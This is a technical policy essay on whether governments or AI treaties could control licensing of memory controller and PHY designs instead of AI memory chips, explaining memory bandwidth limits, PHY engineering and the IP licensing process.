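# Controlling Memory Controller and PHY Designs as an Alternative to Controlling AI Memory Chips

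## What a memory interface is and why controlling its design has been suggested

A memory interface is the circuitry on a processor that moves data between the processor and its separate memory chips. It consists of a memory controller, a digital circuit that selects which commands go to the memory and when, and a physical layer (PHY), a largely analog circuit that sends and receives the electrical signals. Almost every AI accelerator, a chip built to train or run AI models, contains several copies of this interface. Many accelerator designers license ready-made designs for these circuits, known as design IP, from suppliers such as Synopsys, Cadence and Rambus, and build them into their own chips.

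The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI memory to China since December 2024, and several groups of researchers have drafted treaties under which countries would monitor AI chip production. These measures mostly apply to physical goods: memory chips, processors and the machines that make them. An alternative would be to control interface designs. Governments or treaty parties would decide who may license designs for the circuits a processor needs to use fast memory, and would not control the memory chips themselves.

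### Why memory limits AI chips

An AI model is in practice a very large set of numbers called weights. To produce an answer, an accelerator multiplies the user's input by these weights. The weights rarely fit in the small, fast memory on the processor itself (SRAM), so the accelerator keeps them in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) on separate chips and fetches them from there. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that moves between processor and memory each second.

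*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains why this bandwidth so often limits the speed of a language model. The accelerator first processes the whole prompt at once, a phase called prefill, which is usually limited by arithmetic speed. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, a phase called decode. Each new token requires another pass over the weights and over a growing store of intermediate results, the key-value cache, but only a little arithmetic on each number. The arithmetic units therefore spend much of their time waiting for data.

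Faster processors do not help with this, and the gap between processor speed and memory bandwidth has been widening. Ma and Patterson note that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors, measured on 64-bit numbers, rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Computer scientists have called this problem the memory wall since 1994. Fetching data from DRAM also takes roughly a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from memory on the processor, according to the review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

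Memory controls have two limitations. Ma and Patterson liken training to prefill, which tends to be limited by arithmetic speed, so a shortage of bandwidth should slow running a model more than training one. Some accelerators also avoid DRAM. Cerebras and Groq built chips that relied on SRAM alone, though Ma and Patterson report that both companies later had to add external DRAM as models outgrew the chips. The approach has since returned in a supporting role. *MemExplorer* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia system that pairs ordinary accelerators with Groq processors, which together hold 128 GB of SRAM and have no DRAM in their package. A control on DRAM interface designs would not cover such processors.

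### Three kinds of memory and how much data each one moves

Three kinds of DRAM are relevant here. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM dies joined by tiny vertical wires. The stack sits beside the processor on a shared base called an interposer. GDDR7 is the current generation of memory for graphics cards, and its chips sit separately on the circuit board around the processor. LPDDR5X is low-power memory for phones and laptops.

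The same formula gives the bandwidth of all three:

bandwidth (GB/s) = data pins × speed per pin (Gb/s) ÷ 8

One stack of HBM3E, the generation in many current accelerators, has 1,024 data pins that each carry 9.6 Gb/s, for a total of 9,830 Gb/s. Dividing by eight to convert bits to bytes gives 1,229 GB/s, the figure in Rambus' *HBM3 Controller Product Brief*. GDDR7 instead uses few pins that each run very fast.

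| Memory | Data pins | Speed per pin (Gb/s) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Number that matches one HBM3E stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HBM3E stack | 1,024 | 9.6 | 1,229 | 1 |
| One GDDR7 chip | 32 | 32 | 128 | about 10 |
| One LPDDR5X interface | 64 | 8.533 | 68 | about 18 |

These ratios depend on the speed grade. JEDEC (2024), the industry body that sets memory standards, allows for GDDR7 chips of up to 192 GB/s, and seven of those would match the stack. LPDDR5X also comes in a 9.6 Gb/s version, and sixteen of those interfaces would also match the stack. HBM4 doubles the number of pins to 2,048, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March that Rambus had announced a controller for its successor, HBM4E, that supports up to 4.1 TB/s per stack. Matching one such stack would take 32 of the GDDR7 chips in the table. The first HBM stacks, introduced in 2013, delivered 128 GB/s, the same as one of those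 chips.

As a rough example, an accelerator with eight HBM3E stacks takes about 7 milliseconds to read all the weights of a model with 70 billion weights stored at one byte each, so a single user can receive at most around 140 tokens a second. With eight LPDDR5X interfaces instead, the same read takes about 128 milliseconds, and the limit falls to about eight tokens a second. Operators partly compensate by serving many users in one pass, but each user's key-value cache must still be read from memory.

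The main obstacle to matching HBM3E by adding more LPDDR5X is room on the processor. Each memory device needs its own PHY, and the PHYs lie along the edge of the die, where the wires to the memory leave. Wu and colleagues estimate that an HBM3E stack takes up about 11 mm of edge and an LPDDR5X package about 4.1 mm. Matching one HBM3E stack would take eighteen LPDDR5X packages of the speed in the table, which would need about 74 mm. The largest die that today's lithography machines can print measures about 26 by 33 mm, and designers typically reserve two of its sides for memory, which leaves at most 66 mm. On these estimates, a single die could not fit enough LPDDR5X to match even one HBM3E stack. LPDDR5X also uses more power. By the same paper's figures, reading data at 1,229 GB/s takes about 30 watts from HBM3E, 49 from LPDDR5X and 55 from GDDR7.

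Slower memories can still be useful for AI. Qualcomm's AI200 accelerator uses LPDDR, and Tenstorrent builds accelerators around GDDR6, the generation before GDDR7. LPDDR5X also offers much more capacity, with eighteen 16 GB packages storing 288 GB, against 24 GB for the HBM3E stack that Wu and colleagues list. When they searched for the best chip for the decode phase, their simulations favoured off-chip memory with more capacity and less bandwidth. The resulting design produced 2.72 times as many tokens per joule as Nvidia's H100, an HBM accelerator from 2022. The chip has only been modelled, not manufactured, but the result suggests that a designer without HBM could still build an efficient chip for decode.

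### Why a control on memory chips is harder for GDDR7 and LPDDR5X

HBM is fairly convenient to control. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron account for 97% of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). China's leading DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), makes second-generation HBM and is about three to four years behind on the third generation. HBM also has few buyers outside high-end computing, so restricting it disrupts few other industries. It can be connected to the processor only through advanced packaging, a second production bottleneck where a government can monitor or intervene.

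GDDR and LPDDR chips have none of these properties. They go into graphics cards, game consoles, phones and laptops in enormous numbers, pass through many distributors, and need no interposer. A licence requirement on every GDDR7 or LPDDR5X chip would fall mostly on consumer electronics, and an inspector who found a crate of them would learn very little about what they were for. So if a control on HBM works as intended, it gives the firms it shuts out a reason to build accelerators around memory that nobody can practically control.

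The proposal is therefore to control the processor's memory interface instead of the memory chips. A processor cannot use GDDR7 chips without a GDDR7 controller and PHY, and far fewer firms supply those designs than buy the chips. Licensing also involves a much smaller number of transactions. A company may buy millions of memory chips for one product, but it needs to license the interface only once for the processor inside, and it must do so before tape-out, when the finished layout goes to the factory.

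Controlling interface designs would still involve the consumer market, because phone processors need LPDDR5X interfaces and graphics processors need GDDR7 interfaces, and the same designs serve AI accelerators. An authority would have fewer decisions to make, since it would review chip projects instead of shipments, but it would still have to tell accelerator projects from phone projects. A design is also a file, and refusing to license it does not prevent a capable engineering team from creating its own version. The controller and PHY can also come from different suppliers. Rambus' *HBM Controller IP* advertises controllers that customers can pair with their own PHY or another supplier's. The case for the control therefore depends heavily on how hard the circuits are to reproduce.

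### What treaty proposals name as points to monitor

The most detailed published draft of an AI treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organisation that favours halting the development of superhuman AI. Under the draft, an international body would track new AI chips from the factory until they are installed in a declared data centre. It would monitor the fabrication of HBM and logic chips (the processors), as well as testing, packaging and assembly. Scher and colleagues suggest also monitoring key inputs such as extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. They consider the plan feasible because so few firms are involved at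 each step.

The earlier survey *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) similarly recommends tracking chips and their supply chain over searching for secret data centres, partly because developers can increasingly spread a training run across many sites.

No published proposal seems to cover memory interface designs. The closest is Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' article on restricted research, which covers the design of "more performant or more efficient AI chips". Designing a new and faster PHY might well fall under that wording, but licensing an existing one probably would not, since a company that buys a ready-made circuit is not doing research on it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight treaty proposals into categories, none of which covers design IP. Their categories for controlling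 new hardware include export controls on chips and factory equipment, production caps, factory inspections and registries of chip locations. Each category merges many small measures, so a passing mention could have escaped notice, but no proposal appears to treat design IP as a control point in its own right. Outside the treaty literature, *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), examines design software and core design IP together as tools that have become more important to China's semiconductor strategy as export controls expand.

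The omission could be reasonable, because an accelerator with GDDR7 still needs an advanced factory to make its processor, and a treaty that monitored every such factory would catch it there. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such tracking sufficient today, and note that in the worst case the parties could halt production at the few plants concerned. But inspectors at the factory must also know which processors to count. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect to recognise AI chips by features including their large amount of HBM and their specialised circuits for matrix multiplication. An accelerator built around GDDR7 or LPDDR5X would lack the HBM. And since their draft leaves trade in non-AI chips between members unrestricted, its builders could obtain ordinary memory without any report. A licence for an unusually large number of memory interfaces might then be a useful warning.

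### Denial and detection

A control on interface designs could serve two purposes, which call for different rules. The first is denial, in which the authority refuses the design and the applicant ends up with a slower accelerator, a later one or none. This works only to the extent that the applicant cannot get an equivalent circuit elsewhere. The second is detection, in which the authority lets most applicants have the design and records who took it and for what kind of chip. This can work even if the circuit is not especially hard to build, as long as buying it remains cheaper and quicker than building it.

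Koopmanschap and Barten make a related distinction between preventing the uncontrolled acquisition of chips and detecting hidden capacity, meaning chips that already exist outside any monitoring. They expect detection to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a dangerous project falls. Satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's estimated 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Licence records would not help locate the rest, because they concern chips that nobody has made yet. At most, they could stop the hidden stock from growing unnoticed.

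The two purposes also conflict in practice. A firm that is refused a licence has a strong reason to develop the circuit in-house or obtain a copy without permission, and neither creates a licensing record. An authority that mainly wanted to find undeclared projects would therefore approve most applications, while one that wanted to stop them would refuse more and know less about what the refused firms did next.

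## How a controller and a PHY move data, and what makes them hard to build

Every read request passes through both the controller and the PHY, but the PHY is much harder to replace. Engineers write the controller as code and can reuse it in almost any manufacturing process. The PHY must send and recognise electrical pulses that last roughly 50 to 125 picoseconds (ps, trillionths of a second), and it works only if its design suits the transistors, package and wires around it.

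### The controller

A read begins when a processor core needs data that is not in the processor's on-chip memory. The core sends a request with an address across the chip's internal network to the memory controller, which turns the address into commands that the DRAM accepts. DRAM stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. The capacitors sit in rows and columns, and many rows form a bank, which can work independently of other banks. *Terracotta* (Songara, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the controller opens a row with an activate command, copying the row into a buffer, and then sends a read command for the columns it needs. Before it can open another row in the same bank, it has to close the first one with a precharge command.

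The controller first translates the request's address into a particular bank, row and column, a step called address mapping. A poor mapping wastes bandwidth. Banks in the same group share data wires, so two reads from one group must be spaced further apart than two reads from different groups. *Scaling DRAM Technology to Meet Future Demands* (Woo, Elsasser and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial by engineers from Rambus and Samsung, gives the example of a 128-byte request that the controller splits into two reads. If the mapping places both halves in the same bank group, the request occupies three time slots instead of two, unless the controller can fill the gap with another request.

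The controller must also respect the memory's minimum waiting times. For HBM4, *RoMe* (Nam, Baek and colleagues, 2025) assumes 16 nanoseconds (ns) from the activate command to the read command, another 16 ns from the read command to the first data, and 16 ns to close a row. It takes these values from earlier studies because JEDEC had not finalised the HBM4 timings. Transferring the 32 bytes of an ordinary HBM4 read takes only 1 ns. A read therefore takes about 17 ns if the right row is already open, 33 ns if no row is open and 49 ns if the wrong row is open.

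Controllers reorder requests because of these differences. A common rule, called first-ready, first-come-first-served, gives priority to requests for open rows and then to the oldest request. The controller also overlaps work in many banks. A bank can open a new row only every 45 ns, so a bank that delivered 32 bytes per row would use the data wires for 1 ns out of every 45. Nam and colleagues estimate that an HBM4 controller needs a queue of at least 45 requests to keep the wires full. Switching the wires between writing and reading wastes time, so the controller saves up writes and sends them in batches.

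Several maintenance tasks compete with this traffic. The capacitors leak, so the controller must regularly refresh each bank, and in Nam and colleagues' model of HBM4, refreshing a bank blocks it for 280 ns. Opening one row too often can also flip bits in neighbouring rows (Rowhammer), so the controller has to count or limit such accesses. It usually handles error correction as well. A typical module of DDR5, the memory used in ordinary servers, stores 16 bytes of check data with every 64 bytes of data, enough to recover the data even if one whole memory chip fails. Memory errors can interrupt AI training. Woo and colleagues cite Meta's account of training Llama 3 on 16,000 processors, in which there were 419 unplanned interruptions over 54 days and GPU memory was the second most frequent cause.

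A fast controller is hard to build. Waiting times in nanoseconds have barely changed between memory generations, but clocks have become faster, so each wait spans more clock cycles. In DDR5, the 48 ns between two activations of one bank lasts 78 cycles at 3.2 Gb/s per pin and 221 cycles at 9.2 Gb/s. The controller must therefore track more commands at once. Its own logic also cannot run as fast as the memory, so it often has to choose several commands in each of its cycles.

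Language models read weights and key-value caches in long continuous stretches, mostly of several hundred kilobytes or more, so the next request usually falls in a row that is already open. An AI accelerator designed only for language models could therefore probably use a simpler scheduler than a server processor needs, which weakens the case for treating the controller as a chokepoint.

### The boundary between controller and PHY

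The controller passes its commands to the PHY through a set of on-chip signals, which most designers take from a published specification, the DDR PHY Interface (DFI). Several companies wrote it together, according to Design & Reuse's *ARM, Denali, Intel, Rambus, Samsung, and Synopsys Collaborate on DDR PHY Interface*, and anyone could download it. DFI defines how and when commands, write data and read data pass between the controller and the PHY. It doesn't restrict how the controller connects to the rest of the processor or how the PHY communicates with the memory.

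DFI also lets the controller run at a slower clock speed than the PHY. At a ratio of 1:4, for example, the controller runs at a quarter of the PHY's clock speed and sends four time slots' worth of commands at once. The newest version allows ratios from 1:2 to 1:8, according to Sharma's *DFI 6.0 Key Highlights of the Latest DFI Specification* (Cadence, 2026). That version also adds support for HBM4 and LPDDR6, the successor to LPDDR5X, with extra signals for reporting HBM4 data errors. Earlier versions already included signals that let the controller start and stop LPDDR5's data clock, as Synopsys' *DFI 5.0 for Higher Performance in DDR5/LPDDR5 Systems* explains.

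Synopsys' *DDR-PHY Interoperability Using DFI* (2016) points out that a company that designs the controller and PHY together does not need DFI. DFI is useful for joining a controller and a PHY from different suppliers. A firm that could not license a controller could therefore design one to the public DFI specification and connect it to a licensed PHY. A firm that licensed the controller and designed its own PHY would still have to do the harder half of the work.

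### Inside the PHY

Most commercial PHYs are trade secrets, but *A 4.266 Gbps/pin LPDDR4X PHY with an Integrated RISC-V Subsystem*, by Mestice, Feldmann and colleagues, describes a complete one. The university researchers designed it with 32 data pins for LPDDR4X, the generation before LPDDR5, and had it manufactured in GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process. Faster PHYs have the same kinds of parts.

The first part is clock generation. A phase-locked loop, a circuit that multiplies the frequency of a slow, steady reference clock, turns 33 MHz into as much as 2.133 GHz. The PHY sends data on both edges of this clock, which gives up to 4.266 Gb/s per pin. Most designs could distribute one fast clock across the PHY, but in this one the clock and data pins are up to 1.2 mm apart, and carrying a fast clock that far uses power and makes its timing less regular. Mestice and colleagues instead built three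 small clock generators and sent only the slow reference over the long distance.

The PHY then sends each bit through a driver, which pulls the wire towards a high or a low voltage. If the driver's resistance does not match the wire's, part of the signal reflects back and disturbs later bits. Transistors vary from chip to chip, so a driver that could not be adjusted would match the wire on some chips but not on others. The 12 nm design therefore uses drivers adjustable from 40 to 240 ohms and calibrates them against a precise 60-ohm resistor outside the chip.

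On a read, the memory sends the data back with a strobe, a clock signal that marks when each bit is valid. The PHY must start reading the strobe at the right moment, because the strobe wire carries no useful signal between transfers. A receiver amplifies each data signal and reads it as a one if it is above a reference voltage and a zero if it is below. A badly chosen reference makes errors more likely even when the timing is right, so the reference in Synopsys' *HBM4 PHY* is programmable. The receiver in the 12 nm design takes four samples in turn and passes them on together, which lets the digital circuits behind it run more slowly.

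The bits do not all arrive at the same time, because no two wires are exactly the same. Signals take about 5 to 7 ps to cross each millimetre of wire, according to Woo and colleagues. The PHY compensates with delay lines, which are chains of small circuits that hold a signal back by an adjustable amount. The delay lines of Mestice and colleagues adjust the delay in coarse steps of 19 ps and fine steps of less than 1 ps.

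Faster PHYs also need equalisation. *Low-Power Encoding for PAM-3 DRAM Bus* (2024) explains that wires lose more of a signal as it gets faster, and part of each bit spills into the next. A common remedy is decision-feedback equalisation, in which the receiver estimates how much of the previous bits remains on the wire and subtracts it before reading the current one. The subtraction has to finish within roughly the time of one bit, which is partly why fast receivers are hard to build.

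After sampling, the PHY moves the data from the strobe's timing to its own clock and passes it over DFI. The controller lines up the pieces from different groups of pins, checks them for errors and returns the result to the core. The memory itself accounts for about 18 to 38 ns of the total time, according to figures from Woo and colleagues. Much of the rest is spent queueing, which increases as the memory gets busier.

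### Training, and why it has to continue

None of the delays and voltages can be fixed at the design stage, because they depend on the particular chip, memory and board. The PHY finds them by experiment when the system starts up, in a routine called training. It usually includes these steps:

1. The PHY calibrates its drivers and checks that the memory receives commands correctly.
2. In write levelling, it shifts the strobe until the strobe and the clock arrive at the memory together.
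3. In read gate training, it finds the moment at which to start listening for the memory's strobe.
4. It sends and reads back known patterns while it sweeps the delay of each pin, or group of pins, across a range. It records which settings give the right answer and chooses the middle of the working range. It can do the same for the reference voltage.

The data eye is the region of time and voltage in which the receiver reads a bit correctly. Its width matters more than the length of the bit and can shrink faster. Mestice and colleagues measured an eye 0.61 of a bit wide at 1.6 Gb/s, or about 380 ps, but only 0.38 of a bit wide at 2.133 Gb/s, or about 180 ps. The bit became 25% shorter, while the eye became more than 50% narrower. The chip still passed because the standard requires at least 0.35 of a bit.

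The correct settings change while the chip is running. Changes in temperature or supply voltage alter how fast transistors switch, which alters the delay of every circuit on the path. Suppose the eye of an HBM4 signal is 75 ps wide and the PHY samples in the middle, with about 37 ps to spare on each side. If the circuits that carry the strobe have a total delay of 500 ps and heat lengthens it by 8%, the sampling moment slips by 40 ps and the PHY starts to misread data.

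Commercial PHYs therefore track these changes. Synopsys' HBM4 design adjusts its delay lines for voltage and temperature, stores settings for up to four speeds, and can switch between them in under 5 microseconds. Innosilicon's *HBM4/3E Combo PHY & Controller* can retrain automatically and route around faulty wires. These functions have to work for years on every pin of every chip sold, and a laboratory demonstration at room temperature does not test that.

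### How long each symbol lasts

The pulse that a PHY sends on a wire is called a symbol. With two voltage levels, one symbol carries one bit, and its length is simply one divided by the speed per pin:

- HBM4 at 8 Gb/s: 1 ÷ 8 billion = 125 ps
- LPDDR5X at 8.533 Gb/s: 1 ÷ 8.533 billion ≈ 117 ps

GDDR7 uses three voltage levels, a method called PAM3. Two symbols can form 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, enough to encode three bits, which need only 8. Each symbol therefore carries 1.5 bits. At 32 Gb/s, a wire carries 32 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 21.3 billion symbols a second, so each symbol lasts about 47 ps, compared with 31 ps if there were only two levels.

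This calculation assumes that every physical wire runs at 32 Gb/s. Woo and colleagues describe a GDDR7 channel that sends 32 bytes as 16 symbols on eleven wires, although the usual bandwidth formula counts only eight data pins per channel. In a chip with four such channels and a total bandwidth of 128 GB/s, each symbol lasts about 62 ps. GDDR7 leaves the least time by either calculation.

PAM3 also reduces the voltage margin. In an idealised comparison by Woo and colleagues, the eye of a two-level signal is half the supply voltage tall, while each of the two eyes of a PAM3 signal is a quarter. The PAM3 eye is also narrower, at about three-quarters of the 47 ps symbol, or 35 ps. The PHY must find and hold a sampling point within that window for two separate reference voltages. Four-level signalling would carry more bits per symbol but shrink the eye height to a sixth of the supply voltage.

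### Three kinds of PHY

The three memories need quite different PHYs.

| | HBM4 | GDDR7 | LPDDR5X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pins | 2,048 per stack | 32 per chip | 64 per interface |
| Speed per pin (Gb/s) | 8 | 32 | 8.533 |
| Voltage levels | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Time per symbol (ps) | 125 | about 47 | about 117 |
| Usual connection | Silicon interposer | Circuit board | Circuit board or shared package |
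| Main difficulty | Density and power across thousands of wires | Signal loss and small eyes | Low power and changing speeds |

An HBM4 PHY is hard to build mainly because it has so many connections. Nam and colleagues count 120 for each of the 32 channels, or 3,840 for one stack. The contacts are as little as 65 micrometres apart, about a tenth of the spacing on an ordinary chip package. The wires are short, which keeps each signal relatively clean, but a little power wasted on each wire adds up over thousands of them. Designers therefore leave out the resistors that other memories use to absorb reflections at the end of a wire.

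GDDR7 has the opposite problem, with far fewer wires that are each longer and carry data much faster. If two wires differ in length by about 8 mm, their signals arrive a whole symbol apart. An easier option is two-level signaling, which Woo and colleagues note GDDR7 chips also accept at up to 16 Gb/s. A designer who could not make PAM3 work could use it, but would get 64 GB/s from each chip instead of 128 and would need about 19 chips to match one HBM3E stack.

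An LPDDR5X PHY has to save power. Phones spend much of their time idle, so the interface changes speed and wakes up often, and needs correct settings at each speed. The memory also leaves out some of the timing circuits found in DDR5, which saves power but moves work to the processor's side. Inside an LPDDR5X chip, the data clock's path can be 250 to 600 ps longer than the data's, a difference of two to five symbols that the PHY has to compensate for. An accelerator in a data centre runs more steadily, so its designer could drop some of the phone features but would still need the full speed.

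### Why the PHY depends on the process node

Engineers describe what a controller's logic does in a hardware language, and software translates that description into the standard logic cells of a particular factory. Songara and colleagues, for example, used open-source tools and a free 45 nm cell library to translate their controller design, then scaled the results to estimate its size at 10 nm. They published their source code, but their result is an estimate, not a working chip. A real controller still needs work to reach its target speed in each process, though engineers can reuse most of the code from one process to another.

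A PHY has no such general description. Its drivers, receivers and delay lines depend on the exact strength, size and variability of the transistors, and on the position of the contacts to the package. The modelling study *CLIPGen* (2026) shows how the manufacturing process affects a similar circuit, a link between two dies in one package. At the same speed and distance, the modelled link used about 0.77 picojoules (pJ) per bit in TSMC's 16 nm process and 1.2 to 1.4 pJ in the older 45 nm and 65 nm processes. The newer process did not always use less energy, since the 45 nm version was faster than the 65 nm one but used more energy.

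Suppliers therefore sell the PHY as a finished layout for one process. Synopsys lists separate versions of its PHY for HBM2E, an older generation, to suit TSMC's 7 nm, 6 nm and 5 nm-class processes. Some of the PHY is portable too, because the digital part that holds the training logic comes as code. Replacing traditionally analog circuits with digital versions makes more of the PHY portable, and the clock generators in the 12 nm design are fully digital.

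A newer process does not necessarily make the PHY much smaller either. The 12 nm PHY measures 2.89 mm², but its analog circuits occupy only 2.2% of that area and its digital circuits 6.9%. The spacing of the contacts, which have to be 150 micrometres apart, determines the rest. According to its companion paper, *Enhanced LPDDR4X PHY in 12 nm FinFET* (2025), adding six contacts for external sensors enlarged the chip by 0.135 mm², slightly more than the area of the small processor that runs the training, including its memory.

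Because of this dependence, a firm that had obtained a PHY layout for TSMC's 7 nm process would have to redo the layout and test it again before using it at another foundry, even if that foundry's process was also called 7 nm. A stolen or previously licensed PHY is therefore less useful to a firm that has lost access to the foundry it was made for. However, the firm could put the PHY on a separate small die, made in a process where it already works, and connect that die to the main processor. AMD's server processors already keep their memory interfaces on such a die.

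### What published test chips have achieved

Energy per bit is the standard measure of a PHY's efficiency. An accelerator with eight HBM4 stacks moves about 131 trillion bits a second at full speed, so each picojoule per bit adds about 131 watts.

Published results from 2025 and 2026 include a 2 nm PHY for LPDDR6 that runs at 14.4 Gb/s per pin and a receiver for HBM that runs at 14 Gb/s and uses 0.163 pJ per bit. isscc-kb's *Memory*, an index of papers from the International Solid-State Circuits Conference, lists both. In April 2026, Global Unichip Corp. (GUC), a Taiwanese chip design company, announced that it had demonstrated its own HBM4 controller and PHY with real HBM4 memory (Design & Reuse, *GUC Announces 3nm 12 Gbps HBM4 PHY and Controller*). *Link Quality Aware Pathfinding for Chiplet Interconnects* (2026) cites a 3 nm link between dies that uses 0.36 pJ per bit.

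| Circuit | Process node | Speed per pin (Gb/s) | Energy per bit (pJ) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete LPDDR4X PHY | 12 nm | 2.133 measured, 4.266 simulated | about 2.1 (estimate at 4.266) | Mestice and colleagues |
| LPDDR6 PHY | 2 nm | 14.4 | – | isscc-kb |
| HBM4 PHY and controller | 3 nm | 12 | – | Design & Reuse |
| HBM receiver only | – | 14 | 0.163 | isscc-kb |
| PAM3 transceiver for short links | – | 42 | 0.275 | isscc-kb |
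| PAM3 transceiver for short links | 28 nm | 72 | – | isscc-kb |
| Link between dies | 3 nm | 32 | 0.36 | *Link Quality Aware Pathfinding for Chiplet Interconnects* |

The 0.163 pJ and 2.1 pJ figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers only a receiver and the second is derived from Mestice and colleagues' power estimate for their whole PHY, including its clocks and digital logic. The memory uses additional energy. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) models reading HBM4 as taking 6.24 pJ per bit at 4.8 Gb/s and 6.73 pJ per bit at 8 Gb/s, about twice what Wu and colleagues' power estimate for HBM3E implies. The model gives HBM3E and HBM4 nearly the same energy at their top standard speeds, so the gap suggests that the estimates themselves are uncertain.

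The 28 nm result matters most for a control. That process is many generations old, yet the circuit sends 72 Gb/s on a wire, more than twice the speed of first-generation GDDR7. The same index lists a five-wire transceiver from a research group in Suzhou, China, that reaches 112 Gb/s per pin with four-level signalling, also in 28 nm. Good university groups, including Chinese ones, can build fast individual circuits without a leading-edge factory.

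A complete PHY is harder to build than a few fast wires. Mestice and colleagues found only one complete LPDDR4X interface in the earlier literature, an industrial design that was not fully disclosed. Their own chip reached its intended speed only in simulation. On the test bench, without memory attached, it ran at half that speed, which they attribute to the sockets and connections around it. GUC's announcement is stronger evidence of a working product because it involved a complete interface and real memory, but GUC is an established supplier with access to TSMC's best processes. A control on PHY designs would have most of its effect on developers who can build a few fast wires but not a complete interface that works in every chip.

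### When the interface moves into the memory stack

The HBM interface may not stay on the processor's side. Every HBM stack has a base die that connects the DRAM dies above it to the interposer. For HBM4, manufacturers make this die in a logic process, like a processor's, instead of a DRAM process, so it can hold much more complex circuits.

Nam and colleagues propose using it to simplify the controller. In their design, the processor asks for a whole row with a single command, and a circuit on the base die turns this into the usual activate, read and precharge commands at fixed intervals. The processor's controller then needs a queue of two requests instead of 45 and no longer has to track most of the memory's timing rules. Each channel also needs 5 command pins instead of 18, and the saved pins make room for four more channels, which add 12.5% more bandwidth. The researchers have only simulated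 this design, and memory makers would have to adopt it. The processor would still need an HBM PHY.

With custom HBM, the memory maker and the accelerator's designer agree on what the base die contains, and they can even put the whole memory controller there. The processor can then use a general die-to-die link, such as the widely used UCIe standard, instead of a standard HBM PHY, while the circuits that operate the DRAM sit in the stack. At 32 Gb/s per wire, the speed of the 3 nm link in the table, reading at HBM4's 2 TB/s would take about 512 data wires, a quarter of the 2,048 that HBM4 uses.

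A control on HBM PHYs for processors would not cover such a chip. Links between dies have many uses outside memory, so extending the control to them would affect a large part of the chip industry. But the chip's designer would depend on one of the few HBM makers for a custom stack. Controls on memory chips would cover that stack, and a treaty could also cover the design of its base die. As custom stacks spread, the case for controlling the processor's HBM interface may weaken, while the case for controlling the HBM chips becomes stronger.

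Tom's Hardware's *Industry preps cheap HBM4 memory spec with narrow interface* describes SPHBM4, a planned variant of the HBM4 standard that aims for similar bandwidth with fewer pins. Each pin must run faster, so the processor needs a different PHY, but the stack still has a base die and needs advanced packaging. A rule that identified HBM interfaces by pin count would not cover SPHBM4.

GDDR7 and LPDDR5X chips have no such base die. Their controllers and PHYs remain on the processor, or on a separate die that the processor's designer must obtain, so a control on interface designs suits them better than it suits HBM.

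## How interface designs are licensed and who supplies them

A supplier that licenses a memory interface to an accelerator designer delivers the design files well before tape-out, helps fit the circuit into the chip, and is often still involved when the finished chip is first connected to real memory. A control on interface designs has to apply at one of these steps, and the number of projects it affects depends on where the suppliers are based.

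### From choosing a process to a working chip

The designer first chooses a foundry and a process node, because that decides which PHYs it can buy. The selection can be narrow. In the catalogue of HBM designs at Design & Reuse, a website where suppliers advertise circuits for licensing, Synopsys lists HBM4 PHYs for TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm processes but none for Samsung's 4 nm process. SkyeChip, a Malaysian company, advertises an HBM4 PHY for that process.

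If no supplier offers a PHY for the required memory on the designer's process, the designer can switch processes or pay a supplier to port an existing PHY. A port requires a new layout and usually a test chip. Joinsilicon, a Chinese company that licenses interface designs and designs whole chips for customers, allows 90 to 540 days for its development projects, depending on difficulty. A port to an advanced node probably falls towards the upper end, since a test chip takes months to manufacture.

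The two companies then negotiate a fee. Suppliers rarely publish prices. Joinsilicon sets its fees project by project, according to the technical requirements, the amount of customisation and the number of chips the customer expects to make. The customer pays the full fee at the start, or part of it then and the rest at agreed milestones. In 2025 one Chinese server company paid Joinsilicon RMB 34.7 million (about $4.8 million) for licences, which may have covered several circuits. Designing an advanced accelerator can cost many times as much, so whether a project goes ahead rarely depends on the fee itself.

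Joinsilicon's customers may use a design only within the scope of their contract, and suppliers commonly tie a licence to a particular chip or project. A company that licensed an LPDDR5X interface for a phone processor would usually need a new agreement to use the same circuit in an accelerator.

Once the licence is signed, the supplier sends the design files. The controller arrives as code, which engineers call soft IP. The chip designer sets options such as the number of channels, then uses software to turn the code into a layout along with the rest of the chip. The PHY arrives as a hard macro, a finished block of layout for one manufacturing process. The supplier adds manuals and simplified models of the block's outline, timing and behaviour so the designer can place the block and simulate the whole chip. Joinsilicon's customers have five days to check a delivery before accepting it.

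Some suppliers never give the customer the full PHY layout, the file that would be most useful to copy. They provide only the outline and the models, and send the layout to the foundry, which inserts it into the chip at tape-out. Suppliers do this for commercial reasons, but it would also help an authority stop a project after the parties had signed the licence.

Integration takes up much of the time before tape-out. The designer places the PHY at the edge of the die, plans its power supply and routes its signals through the package. A mistake in any of these steps can use up a timing margin of a few tens of picoseconds, so the supplier's engineers review the plans and send corrected files if needed. The designer, or a design company working for it, then sends the complete layout to the foundry, which makes the photomasks.

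The first chips come back some months later. Engineers connect them to real memory and run the training routine. If it fails, they often need the supplier's help, because an outsider cannot easily tell a fault in the PHY from a fault in the package, the power supply or the memory. Joinsilicon supports its licensees free for 12 months after delivery and may charge an annual fee after that. A licensee with a complicated chip could still be testing it when the free support ends.

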